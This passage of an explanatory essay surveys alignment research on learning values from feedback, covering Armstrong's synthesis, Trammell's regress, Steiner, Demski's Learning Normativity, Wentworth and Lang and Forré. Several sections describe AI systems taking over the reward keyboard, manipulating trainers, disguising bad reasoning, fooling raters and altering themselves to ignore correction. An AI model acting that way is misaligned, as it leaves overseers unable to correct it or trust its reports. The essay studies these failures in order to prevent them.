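The last step is necessary because the designers' default method ignores inconsistency. In this example, the default has a weight of 3 and people's objection to it has a weight of 1. The short, accurate summary now wins easily.

The chain ends with the default method. People's views about the method can change it only in specific ways, which prevents a self-endorsing preference from dominating the process. Armstrong's example of such a preference is the wish for a simple moral system, which is itself simple. But the designers choose the default weight, which determines how far anyone can change the method.

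In the toy model, a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, but it has no preference between an egg on the conveyor belt and an egg anywhere else. The default method fills this gap by giving eggs on the belt odd values, including positive ones. The robot also has a higher-level preference that only the bins should matter, which removes those values.

One critic of the agenda liked it better than most proposals for value learning but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent a long time designing features that humans could understand, and then much larger models with few such features did better. The critic also distrusted the higher levels, because people often say things about good reasoning that would be disastrous if a system acted on them. Extra levels could therefore make the result worse. Armstrong's method would handle such statements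 one at a time, without an overall model of the person that might show which ones to ignore.

Another commenter doubted that a system could extend partial preferences to every possible situation. For example, someone may value conscious happiness without being able to tell which unfamiliar physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

Armstrong argues that the method aims to be adequate rather than elegant, and that even a poor approximation of it could avoid disasters. For example, a system might consider ending all human contact because contact can be painful. Most people would obviously reject this, and a very intelligent system trying to approximate the synthesis should realise that. But this defence assumes that the ideal synthesis captures what people care about. Armstrong gave the approach a chance of 10% or a little more of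 leading to safe AI.

The synthesis still ends in a utility function for the AI system to optimise, but the designers choose the default method and its weight rather than the function itself.

### An infinite chain that settles down

Philosophers face a similar regress when they ask how to act under uncertainty about moral principles or rules for making decisions. Someone unsure which of two rules to follow needs a further rule to decide, and may be unsure about that one too. The economist Philip Trammell proved that, under certain conditions, a person can be uncertain at every level and still reach a definite answer.

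Suppose a lively summary is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to readers, and the assistant gives equal probability to two rules for valuing it. The averaging rule uses the expected value, which is 0.5. The cautious rule uses the midpoint between the expected value and the worst case, which is 0.25. Since the assistant doesn't know which answer is right, it applies both rules to the two answers. The averaging rule now gives 0.375, and the cautious rule gives 0.3125, the midpoint between 0.375 and 0.25.

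| Round | Averaging rule | Cautious rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.016 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

If a plain summary is certain to be worth 0.4, the rules at first disagree about which summary is better, but from the second round onwards both rules favour the plain one. If the plain summary were worth exactly one third, no finite number of rounds would settle the comparison, although a short proof shows that the two summaries are equal in value.

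Trammell's main result requires a finite number of rules that express values on the same scale. Each rule must give an answer in every case, and small changes in the values it receives must cause only small changes in its answer. The same rule must be correct at every level. When the answers at one level differ, the right value must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest. Trammell calls this last condition the Dominance Principle, and it is why the range keeps shrinking.

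The common scale matters because rescaling the values after each round can make two options swap places forever, as in an example by the philosopher William MacAskill. Trammell rules out such rescaling. If small changes can cause jumps, or if different rules are correct at different levels, the range may stop shrinking before it reaches a single value. Trammell proves that the range still shrinks to a single value if the chain continues past all the finite levels into the infinite ordinals, but no machine could work through such a chain one level at a time.

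The Dominance Principle excludes what Trammell calls stubborn rules, such as valuing every option at its worst case. Giving such a rule even a small probability can decide the outcome. Suppose an option has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. At every level, the assistant gives 99% probability to the averaging rule and 1% to the worst-case rule. The averaging rule's answer starts at 0.99 and falls by 1% in each round. It is below 0.5 after 69 rounds and keeps falling towards zero, so the assistant eventually prefers an option certain to be worth 0.0001.

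If the assistant also gives some probability to a rule that values every option at its best case, the range never shrinks. Trammell finds the preference for 0.0001 deeply counterintuitive but admits that he cannot fully rule out stubborn rules. His partial reply is that the range can still close if the chain keeps returning to levels where every rule under consideration compromises.

Even when the answers settle, they may be wrong. In the example with the lively summary, if the averaging rule starts with a probability of 90%, the value settles at about 0.45 instead of 0.33, so the assistant publishes the lively summary after all. If the rule starts at 10%, the value settles at about 0.26. Further reflection never removes the influence of the starting probabilities.

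A designer who relied on this answer would therefore replace a fixed loss function with a fixed set of rules, their probabilities and a common scale. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Metanormative regress* that the regress forces us to accept at least one norm that applies to everyone, whatever they believe. The Dominance Principle could be such a norm. Shah made the point more practically to Demski, saying that designers always have to specify something, even if it is only the code.

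### Learning without true values

In the post series *Reducing Goodhart* (2021), Steiner denies that there is one set of true values for the chain to reach. People are physical systems, and to infer what they want, we have to choose how to model them. One model of a reader might include a wish to be informed, and another a wish to feel informed. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine which model is right. Steiner thinks that even exact knowledge of the reader's brain could be consistent with both models, with no fact about which is true.

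Steiner contrasts two pictures of Goodhart's law. In Absolute Goodhart, people have true values, any learned proxy differs from them at least slightly, and optimising hard for the proxy turns that difference into a disaster. In Relative Goodhart, one can only compare different sets of inferred values with each other. Those sets mostly agree about familiar situations and disagree about extreme ones. Steiner thinks the whole idea of people having preferences breaks down where the sets disagree, and that there is no hidden ideal world to find there, so a system should be cautious about taking the world in that direction.

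Success then means that the system models people in ways they approve of, resolves conflicts between models in ways they accept, and keeps the world in a state where it still makes sense to describe people as having preferences. The summary assistant would mostly write summaries that do well under both models of the reader, and would learn from people what to do when it can't. It would not try to change readers so that feeling informed was enough for them. It could succeed with any of a range of reasonable interpretations of what readers want, which is much easier than matching one exact function.

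This is close to Armstrong's idea of defining values by a procedure. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, he argues that even if true values exist, it is more useful to ask whether the definition is good. Unlike his agenda, *Reducing Goodhart* does not aim to end with a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues against treating human preferences as basic, and finds that most approaches to alignment make similar assumptions.

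People can make acceptable decisions without agreeing on a correct set of values, according to *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024). The post considers an account by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms in which Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Each can rank the outcomes, but they have no common unit for comparing how much each would enjoy the cookie.

Alice can divide the difference between her best and worst outcomes by her estimate of the same difference for Bob. If she puts these at 3 and 2, the ratio is 1.5. Bob makes his own estimate, and neither can check the other's. Narens and Skyrms use these ratios to predict which convention the two will settle on. The convention could have been different, but it may still be acceptable to both. An AI system could aim to predict and follow such conventions without looking for a correct value behind them.

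But people can also settle on conventions because one side has more power. Bob might have grabbed the cookie, and Alice might have got used to it. Steiner's standard, which is based on what people approve of, could rule out such conventions, but it is circular because a system needs some model of people to learn how they want it to model them.

Steiner accepts the circularity and sees no need for a deeper justification. He lists several problems he has not solved, including how simple a system's starting state could be if it must still learn that humans are the things it should learn about. A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. The system then can't avoid unfamiliar situations and has to rely on what it has learned about how people want it to handle them.

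Under this answer, the system no longer needs one correct loss function, but it still needs a first model of people. That model does not have to be right, as long as people can correct it and the system understands their corrections well enough to change how it interprets them.

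## Feedback that can be doubted, reinterpreted and aimed at reasoning

Corrections can be wrong too. A rater may misread the article, press the wrong button or score harshly because they are hungry. *Learning Normativity* assumes that no piece of feedback, whether a score, a rule or a demonstration, deserves complete trust. A system that learns under this assumption must be able to take back what it concluded from any piece of feedback.

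### Probabilities and strengths

In ordinary Bayesian learning, a system that accepts a claim as fact gives it a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower that. If a rater marks a summary as accurate and the assistant records the summary's accuracy as a fact, a hundred later complaints will not reduce the probability it gives to the summary being accurate.

Jeffrey updating, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, avoids this by having the teacher set a probability below 1. A rater might set the probability that a summary is accurate to 0.8. The system then sets the probability of any other claim to 0.8 times its probability if the summary is accurate, plus 0.2 times its probability if the summary is inaccurate. In Demski's example, someone labels a picture as 90% likely to be a cat and 9% likely to be a dog, with the last 1% spread over everything else.

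With virtual evidence, the teacher states only how strongly the feedback supports a claim. A strength of 4 to 1 means that the feedback is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the system multiplies its odds by four. Suppose the system starts with even odds that a summary is accurate. A label of strength 4 to 1 in favour raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If another rater then gives a label of strength 9 to 1 against, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31.

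The result would be the same if the labels had arrived in the opposite order. With Jeffrey updating, the order would matter. If the second rater set the probability to 0.1, that number would replace the first rater's 0.8, so the result would depend only on the last rater.

Jeffrey updating also requires more of the teacher. Suppose the assistant has checked a summary against the article and is 95% sure that it is accurate. A rater who is 80% sure agrees. Under Jeffrey updating, the assistant adopts the rater's number, so its confidence falls to 80% even though the rater agreed. To prevent this, the rater would have to work out what the assistant should believe given everything it knows, which Demski expects to be a big problem in practice. Virtual evidence avoids the problem because the assistant combines the rater's judgment with its own. It multiplies its odds of 19 to 1 by the rater's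 4 to 1 and gets 76 to 1, or nearly 99%.

### Why strength is not enough

Giving each label a fixed strength still doesn't account for how labels depend on one another. Suppose a rested rater judges a summary correctly 80% of the time, so one verdict has a strength of 4 to 1. Ten independent verdicts of "bad" then have a combined strength of over a million to 1. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten raters are hungry, and that hungry raters call every summary bad. The probability of ten "bad" verdicts is then about 20% if the summary is bad and 10% if it is good, so their combined strength is only about 2 to 1.

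Under the same assumptions, a single verdict of "bad" has a strength of about 2.9 to 1, so ten unanimous verdicts are weaker evidence than one. Ten rested raters would rarely all agree, even about a bad summary, so their agreement suggests that they were hungry. Multiplying fixed strengths cannot produce this result. The assistant needs hypotheses about raters as well as summaries. It also needs to keep the original scores, so that it can later work out how much of each conclusion came from scores given before lunch.

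Labels can also use categories that turn out to be ill-defined. Demski's example is a system that learns from people's labels of foods as fruit or vegetables, then decides that the distinction isn't useful for classifying plants or for cooking. Each label, however strong, supported a claim that the system no longer finds meaningful. But throwing the labels away would waste information, since people who call a tomato a vegetable reveal something about how they eat it. Similarly, if people teach a system formal grammar and it finds that the rules have exceptions, it should keep what was right about the rules.

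People also use words loosely. Someone who calls a summary "weird" usually means that it is unusual, but sometimes means that it is bad. Someone who claims not to understand an argument may be refusing to endorse it. Demski wants feedback to be reinterpretable, meaning that the system attaches several possible meanings to each piece of feedback and learns which of them people intend. This conflicts with the usual way of training a system, because a loss function needs a particular rule for turning feedback into a score, and here the system is still learning that rule.

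### Messages chosen to be understood

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested that a system should read feedback as an attempt to communicate. His example in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* is a game in which Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to work out which. She can send only one of three messages, all of which they both know.

| Message | Literal reading | Reading if Alice wants Bob to guess correctly |
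|---|---|---|
| My object is round | Circle | Circle |
| My object is red | Triangle or circle, equally likely | Triangle |
| This is not a pipe | Any of the three, equally likely | Square |

Bob gets from the literal reading to the other one by asking which message Alice would have sent for each object. If she had the circle, she would have said "round", which identifies it with certainty, so "red" means the triangle. The remark about the pipe then means the square, since neither of the other messages is true of it. If Bob repeats this reasoning with his new reading, he gets the same reading again, so it is a fixed point.

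In symbols, let P₀(X | "M") be the probability of meaning X after a literal reading of message M. Bob's final probabilities P must satisfy

P(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximises P(X | "M"), given X) × P₀(X | "M").

Wentworth calls the assumption behind the first factor a communication prior. It could be useful for interpreting feedback on summaries. For example, a form might let an editor tick only one of two complaints, "inaccurate" or "too long". If the editor ticks "too long", the assistant can infer that the summary is probably accurate, because the editor would have considered inaccuracy more important.

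The equation usually has many solutions. Suppose a rater can send only "fine" or "good", and both words are literally true of both adequate and excellent summaries. The rater and the assistant could agree that "fine" means adequate and "good" means excellent, or the reverse, and either code would satisfy the equation. Starting from the literal reading would not help the assistant choose between the codes.

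Real people also don't choose their words perfectly. The editor may have ticked the first complaint that applied and stopped reading. Wentworth therefore wants to replace the ideal Alice with a rough model of how a human picks messages. He hopes a system that starts close enough to the right model will correct the remaining errors. He even wants the system to treat its own source code as a message, so that if the code contained a small bug, the system could infer that its programmers had intended something else.

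According to *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, the idea solves almost none of the core problems of alignment, since it still needs a good enough model of people and a good enough way of pointing to their values. The idea is attractive because these might not need to be perfect, and because researchers could use toy models to study how large an error the system can recover from. Wentworth also acknowledged that a system allowed to override everything, including its own code, has no fixed assumptions to fall back on when something goes wrong.

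Demski objected that starting with a model of communication forces designers to hard-code one, and the system may never move beyond it. Treating the source code as a message could in principle avoid this problem, but he thought it would be very difficult. He preferred to work out how a system could learn at every level, then teach it about communication along with everything else. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory showing that a system could outgrow its first model of communication.

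### Models of what evaluators believe

People may also express themselves perfectly but be mistaken about what they are judging. The raters who rewarded a robot for holding its hand in front of a ball thought it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback as a judgement of the behaviour people believe they saw. The robot would then learn that people like grasping, rather than a hand held in front of a ball.

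In their model, people value behaviour for its features. Each feature has a weight, which is negative if people dislike that feature. The true value of a piece of behaviour is the weighted sum of its features. People score it using the same weights, but apply them to the features they think it has. The learner knows both the actual features and the believed ones, and works out the weights from the scores.

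In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. The numbers in the table show how strongly each feature is present.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 determine two of the weights. If n is the weight of non-linear telling and m is the weight of moral lessons, then n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n is 2 and m is −1. Story 3 then gives scariness a weight of 1, and story 1 gives rule-breaking a weight of −2. These four ratings are enough to predict how Alice would rate any story with known features. If the learner also knew that Alice's weights for scariness and moral lessons were exact opposites, it would not need story 3.

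Their central theorem shows that the scores determine the true values of all behaviour if the features of every possible piece of behaviour can be obtained by adding and subtracting multiples of the features people believed they saw. If the learner knows nothing about people's weights in advance, this condition is also necessary. When it fails, some change in those weights would leave every score the same but alter what the system should do.

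Another of their examples shows how it can fail. Reviewers judge code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece is valid but contains a vulnerability, and the reviewers notice no vulnerabilities in it or any other piece. Their scores are then compatible with any weight for vulnerabilities, so the learner might conclude that people like them.

The learner can use the reviewers' own feedback to correct their mistake if they also score a piece of code whose vulnerability they notice. Suppose they give 2 points to the code whose vulnerability they missed and −3 to otherwise similar code whose vulnerability they spotted. The learner infers that validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5, so it lowers its valuation of the first piece from 2 to −3.

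But the learner must know that the reviewers made the mistake. If it wrongly assumed that they had seen the first vulnerability, and it had no other example, it would take their 2 points for that code as evidence that they don't mind vulnerabilities at all. The learner must also be able to find vulnerabilities that the reviewers miss. This is plausible if it is more capable than they are, but then what it learns about their values depends on its own account of the facts.

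Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down exactly what a person believes. They prove that a learner can use a different belief model if that model can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the correct model allows and leaves no ambiguity in the values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts people use, but they call this suggestion preliminary. The work is theoretical and rests on proofs and small worked examples, not experiments with real evaluators.

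Like the communication prior, this is an interpretation model. It handles an important kind of error that the Boltzmann model treats as noise, but the designers still choose its form, including the assumption that people add up weighted features.

### The order in which feedback arrives

Demski wants a system that can revise its interpretation model without limit, but such a system could explain away all feedback, for example by blaming every complaint on the person being hungry. His follow-up post, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, describes two conflicting requirements. Robust listening means people can always correct the system, however far it has gone wrong, while arbitrary reinterpretation means the system can completely change what it takes their feedback to mean.

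Shah, who doubted that a system needs to learn at every level, posed a dilemma to Demski about the order of feedback. If the order matters, bad early feedback can lock the system into misinterpreting all later feedback. If it doesn't matter, the system cannot consistently improve its interpretation over time.

For example, an assistant might be told early on to ignore raters who sound annoyed, and an annoyed rater might then object that this instruction was a mistake. An assistant that has already adopted the instruction ignores the objection, whereas one that heard the objection first might have been more careful. Labels with fixed strengths avoid this problem only because nothing the system learns can change how strong a label is.

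The other side of the dilemma is somewhat less rigid than it sounds. In the example with ten raters, a Bayesian learner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the verdicts arrive in, and it still reinterprets earlier verdicts in light of later ones. It can do this because its designers gave it the hypothesis that raters might be hungry. However, it cannot adopt an interpretation outside its initial hypotheses.

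Demski proposed keeping all the raw feedback in one pool. The system begins with a naive, literal reading of everything in the pool. This gives it a slightly better idea of what people meant, which it uses to reinterpret the whole pool. It repeats this until another round changes nothing, or until its designers stop it because they fear that the interpretation is drifting. People then use the system for a while, add new feedback and restart the process from the beginning.

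A small calculation shows what restarting can achieve. Suppose the assistant estimates the quality of one summary from scores between 1 and 5. It starts with the plain average, then gives each score a weight of 1/(1 + d²), where d is the score's distance from the current estimate, so more distant scores count less. The weighted average becomes the new estimate. Three hungry raters give the summary 1, and two rested raters give it 5. Later, three more rested raters also give it 5.

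| Scores in the pool | Starting estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three 1s and two 5s | 2.6, the plain average | 1.17 |
| Three 1s and five 5s | 1.17, carried over | 1.65 |
| Three 1s and five 5s | 3.5, the new plain average | 4.85 |

An assistant that continues from its old estimate has learned to distrust high scores, so the three new ones barely change that estimate. An assistant that restarts gives all eight scores equal weight at first and ends close to 5. Its result does not depend on the order of the scores, but it still uses the refined weights rather than the literal average, and in this sense Demski's reply escapes the dilemma.

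Restarting doesn't remove the danger of bad feedback. Before the last three scores arrived, it would have made no difference, because most of the pool was misleading and the refinement made the error worse. The designers choose the literal reading, which determines the fixed point the system reaches. Shah asked again whether the first few pieces of feedback would lock in a bad interpretation. Demski said they couldn't, because all the feedback collected so far shapes the first reading after a restart. When the exchange ended, Shah still did not follow, suspected that they had misunderstood each other about the details, and thought that writing the procedure in code would be the way to find out.

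Demski is right about the ideal procedure, but he concedes that retraining a large system after every interaction would be intractable. Practical versions would often have to continue from a partly trained system, so the order of feedback would matter again. Such a system might start ignoring feedback on important matters because it was sure that people were wrong. Demski suggests teaching the system to aim for the result it would have reached by restarting with everything it now knows. He admits that this lesson would have to come early in training, so Shah's point about early feedback still applies to it.

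Order also has an indirect effect that restarting cannot remove. People comment on the summaries they see, and the current version of the assistant determines which ones they see. If an early mistake led it to stop covering a subject, the pool would contain little feedback about that subject, however often the system reread the pool.

### Feedback about reasoning

Suppose two versions of the assistant write the same accurate summary. One worked out what the article said, and the other predicted what its rater would approve of. No score for the summary can distinguish them, but only the first is likely to stay accurate when raters can't check the facts. Process-level feedback is about how the system reached its answer, so people could use it to approve of the first version's reasoning and reject the second's.

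Demski thinks feedback on a system's reasoning is the only way to deal with some failures, including wireheading. Suppose a system that writes summaries is trying to explain the rewards it receives. One hypothesis is that the reward is whatever someone enters at the keyboard, and another is that it reflects how good the summary is. The keyboard hypothesis fits every reward perfectly, while the other fits worse whenever a rater makes a mistake. More data therefore favours the keyboard hypothesis, which gives the system a reason to take over the keyboard. More data also favours the hypothesis that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates, which makes manipulated feedback as good as any other. People could counter these hypotheses by telling the system directly that they are the wrong way to think about reward, even though they predict well.

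They could do so only if they could see how the system reasons, which Demski acknowledges is often very difficult. He expects people to judge simple cases and the system to have to apply the lesson to harder ones. Feedback about reasoning is also a proxy. Just as a model can reduce detected cheating by hiding it better, a system under pressure to avoid bad-looking reasoning might learn to make its reasoning look good without improving it.

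People must also be able to direct this feedback at every part that learns. In an obvious design, a writing module produces summaries, and an overseeing module uses people's comments on the writer's reasoning to adjust the writer. But the overseer learns too, and it might learn to approve whatever reasoning raters are likely to accept. It would then train the writer to produce reasoning that raters accept instead of being accurate. Even if people noticed, they could not correct the overseer, because it applies all their comments to the writer. Adding a second overseer for the first would leave the second without oversight.

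Demski calls this a separate inner alignment problem for the overseer. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the standard its designers trained it on, rather than something else that happened to score well. He proposes whole-process feedback instead, which can apply to every adaptive part of the system, including the part that handles feedback. A single learner would replace the chain of overseers and accept criticism of its own reasoning, including its reasoning about criticism.

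A system that judges itself can also misinterpret criticism in its own favour. Demski hopes that if the system starts with simple, trustworthy interpretations, each correction will make it better at understanding the next one. He considers this starting point very important but has not shown how to ensure it.

One commenter on *Learning Normativity* suggested that the overseer could be a human with help from an earlier version of the system. Training would teach the system to satisfy this overseer and to imitate the overseer's judgements. People would stay involved at each stage, but the result would depend on how well they could use the earlier version to examine the new one.

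### Complete feedback and accepting correction

In 2024 Demski connected whole-process feedback with corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction from people. He proposed a weak form of corrigibility in which people have complete feedback, meaning they can make any change to the system through feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives them only partial feedback, because they can choose the rewards but can't directly change the hypotheses the system uses to explain those rewards.

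He described the idea in terms of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a simulated market in which programs called traders bet on statements, and the price of a bet on a statement is the probability assigned to it. Traders that bet well become richer and have more influence on prices. Feedback is complete if a human trainer can add any trader to this market. The trainer could cancel out an existing trader by adding one that calculates its trades and makes the opposite ones.

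Such a system accepts all the feedback it has already received, but it need not do whatever it expects people to say later. People could train it not to trust feedback it would get by manipulating them. Demski calls feedback legitimate when it does not come from such manipulation, and he wants the system to work to keep its feedback legitimate. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, no reward can count against the hypothesis that a good action is whatever people will reward.

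Demski presents complete feedback as necessary for safety, in the sense that no restricted form of feedback can rule out every dangerous hypothesis. He does not consider it sufficient, because the trainer must still recognise dangerous hypotheses and object to them. A hypothesis that leads the system to manipulate its trainer could also gain influence, since the manipulated trainer would reinforce it.

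One commenter thought it odd to describe corrigibility in terms of logical induction, which concerns beliefs. People don't normally take accepting correction to mean that a system can be made to believe the sky is green, though that ability may be useful. The commenter also warned that if training keeps adjusting the system to make better predictions, it may find a way around any human edit that makes its predictions worse.

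Demski replied that a prediction can work like an action if people or machines respond to it. For example, a system may predict that it will stand up, and another part of the system may then make it stand. The prediction is correct, but a prediction that it would stay seated would have been correct too. Training for accuracy gives no reason to prefer either prediction, so the commenter agreed that the designers need another way to choose. Demski and the commenter disagreed mainly about feedback that goes against the evidence. Another commenter wanted to see the mathematics, including how adding a trader amounts to giving feedback, and Demski agreed that his explanation was inadequate.

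Demski left two technical questions open. One is what such a system can provably learn. Standard guarantees, such as those for Solomonoff induction (an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of its data), concern the system's predictions of its observations, and the hypotheses behind those predictions need only be useful. If people can also give feedback on the hypotheses, a guarantee would have to cover everything in the system. He thinks a modified version of the criterion for logical induction would provide one, but he had not worked it out.

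The other question is whether designers can remove two bad incentives at once. A system may have a reason to manipulate people if it treats manipulated feedback as legitimate. If it treats such feedback as corrupt, it may instead have a reason to alter itself to ignore any future feedback it considers corrupt. A system with a wrong idea of legitimacy could then ignore the feedback it needs to correct that idea.

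## Sharing feedback between levels

A system that learns at every level needs feedback at level 60 as well as level 1, and people cannot supply it separately for each level. Suppose the summary assistant has L levels and needs n labels to learn each one separately, for a total of nL. If it can instead learn what the levels have in common from n labels, and then needs only m more for each level, the total is n + mL. With six levels, n = 1,000 and m = 50, sharing reduces the total from 6,000 labels to 1,300.

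Even this reduction isn't enough for an endless series of levels, because mL grows without limit unless m is zero. Above some level people will give no feedback, and the assistant will have to rely entirely on the common part. So Demski needs sharing to reduce the feedback needed at levels where people give a little, and also to make learning possible at levels where they give none, which is much harder to defend.

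*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* argues that the lower levels also need feedback to be shared between levels, because a system that is very unsure how to learn can hardly learn anything. For example, the assistant might think it equally likely that raters give good summaries high scores or that, like the anti-rational rater, they give good summaries low scores. If it has no other opinion about the summaries, even a million scores will leave each summary with a 50% chance of being good. The assistant could learn which summaries are alike, but not which ones people want. A single lesson at level 3 about how to read the scores would let it use all of them to learn which summaries are good.

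### Striking out one hypothesis helps its neighbours

Ordinary Bayesian learning does not spread lessons of this kind. For example, there might be four equally likely hypotheses about how to judge summaries, with A1 and A2 in one branch and B1 and B2 in another. Hypotheses in the same branch share a design, like computer programs that begin with the same lines of code. People inspect A1 and reject it because it is malign, meaning that it predicts their scores well but would lead the assistant to act against their wishes. The remaining probabilities must add up to 1, so each rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. A2 gains as much as B1 and B2, even though it shares A1's design.

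In *Learning Normativity*, Demski describes this problem for Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses are programs. The opening of a program can define a new programming language for the rest of it, so a bad opening is good reason to distrust every program that shares it. But deleting one of these programs makes the others more probable, so people would have to find and delete every malign program themselves.

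The system can do better if it also has a hypothesis about why A1 was malign. Suppose each branch independently has a 0.5 chance of being bad, and a hypothesis is malign with probability 0.9 in a bad branch and 0.1 in a good one. Before any inspection, A2 has a 0.5 chance of being malign. Discovering that A1 is malign raises the probability that their branch is bad to 0.9, so the chance that A2 is malign rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If people had found A1 harmless, the chance for A2 would have fallen to 0.18.

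The last column of the table below multiplies the probability of each remaining hypothesis by its chance of being harmless, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Weight at first | After people strike out A1 | With branch quality included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| B1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| B2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The same calculation works for a fault that can occur at several levels, such as favouring judgements that flatter the system. At level 2, an assistant with this fault might give most weight to the qualities its summaries already have. At level 3 it might discount harsh scores, and at level 4 it might approve any learning rule that raises its average. In this version, a general tendency to self-flattery replaces the bad branch, and the probabilities stay the same. If people find the fault at level 3, the chance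 of finding it at level 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.82, before anyone has given feedback there. If they also find it at level 2, the chance rises only a little further, to 0.89.

These results depend on how strongly faults at different levels are correlated. If the fault occurs with probability 0.6 in systems that have the tendency and 0.4 in those that don't, finding it at level 3 raises the chance at level 4 only from 0.5 to 0.52. Designers could estimate the correlation by inspecting many trial systems and counting how often the fault appears at several levels of the same system, but only for levels where they can recognise the fault.

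Some part of the system must also judge which branches or tendencies are bad, and that part can itself be malign. Demski suggests treating feedback about one level as data for the next, so that hypotheses evaluate one another and themselves. This makes the arithmetic much harder, because the system's trust in a hypothesis may depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis. Evidence against hypothesis A2 could also raise trust in hypothesis B1, merely because A2 had counted against B1. Demski thinks such side effects seem to violate Bayes' rule and says it is quite unclear how they should work. When a commenter guessed that a couple of people could solve the problem part-time within a few years, Demski did not claim that it would take longer, but he warned that easy answers to each of his requirements might not work together.

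### How feedback at level 3 could reach level 6

Shah could not see how feedback at one level would help at the others. Demski conceded that *Recursive Quantilizers II* had not explained this, and in the discussion he described several ways it could happen. The example used here to illustrate them is feedback about a level 3 judgement, in which people tell the assistant it was wrong to discount a particular harsh score.

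One way feedback can spread between levels is through the parts they share. A single model must answer questions about summaries, values and learning rules, and Demski assumes that it represents its answers compactly. It then has to reuse internal machinery across levels, and in a neural network the same units would contribute to all of them. Whatever led the model to discount the score probably affects its judgements elsewhere, so training that removes the cause will change those judgements too. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a large model may have enough room to store the correction as an exception and leave the cause in place.

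When people correct a level 3 judgement, they also give an example of good level 4 judging, because level 4 judges decide whether level 3 judgements are sound. Level 5 judges should approve of level 4 judges that would have made the same correction, and level 6 judges should approve of level 5 judges that do so. One correction therefore provides some evidence about every level above the one it corrects.

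A label gives weaker evidence about higher levels. If each of the three steps from the label to level 6 is 90% reliable and their errors are independent, all three hold only about 73% of the time. Many different judges could also have made the same correction. One might have checked whether the rater was really hungry, while another might have predicted what people would say and given that as its verdict. A single example can't show which kind of judge made the correction, and Demski wants to exclude the kind that predicts people's verdicts.

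The way people reason at one level can also give the assistant evidence of what they endorse at the next. For example, if editors always check surprising claims against a second source, they probably also believe that such checks are a good idea. But this inference fails in the example that motivates level 3, because raters who score harshly before lunch would not endorse the habit. Demski wants the system to learn caution from such failures and from direct instruction. He expects that whatever makes the inference reliable or unreliable at one level will often do the same at others.

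Some feedback applies to every level from the start, so it doesn't need a pathway between them. Advice on reasoning about probabilities is useful for judging both a summary and a learning rule. So are warnings about hypotheses with goals of their own, which Demski considers even more important. Process-level feedback often applies this broadly because it concerns a way of thinking, whatever the subject.

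### What theory says about the savings

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem in which one learner faces many related tasks. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) uses the example of handwritten characters. Recognising an A and recognising a B are separate tasks, but straightening a tilted character first helps with both. A learner that doesn't know this can discover it by working on many characters at once.

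Baxter proves that when such a learner has T tasks, the number of examples it needs per task is at most proportional to a + b/T. Here a reflects how many examples a task would need if the learner already knew the common part, and b measures the complexity of the common parts it has to choose from. The total across all tasks is therefore at most proportional to aT + b, which has the same form as mL + n.

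In Baxter's neural network version, the common part computes a set of features from the input, and each task combines those features in its own way. Apart from constants, a is the number of features and b is the number of adjustable weights used to compute them. With 50 features and 1,000 weights, one task needs 1,050 examples, four tasks need 300 each, and 100 tasks need 60 each. If there is no common part to learn, b is zero and adding tasks saves nothing. If the tasks have nothing of their own to learn, a is effectively zero and the number of examples per task falls in proportion to 1/T.

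An upper limit on its own doesn't prove that sharing helps, since separate learners might need far fewer examples than their own upper limit. Baxter therefore also proves a lower limit of nearly the same form for networks whose units output one of two values, so any learner given many fewer examples than this will fail on some set of tasks.

A separate theorem covers tasks the learner has not seen. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) formally defines learning to learn as this ability to learn new tasks after seeing enough examples of enough old ones. In the network above, a learner with good features would need only about 50 examples for each new task. But Baxter's proof may require as many training tasks as there are weights in the common part, again ignoring constants. In practice, far fewer tasks seem to be enough. In one experiment, features learned from 400 Japanese characters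 worked for about 2,600 others, although the features had several hundred thousand parameters.

Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, measures the saving in information instead of examples. The learner doesn't know the right prior for its tasks, only a set of candidates that includes it. As the number of tasks T grows, the information needed per task approaches

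a′ + b′ (log T)/T,

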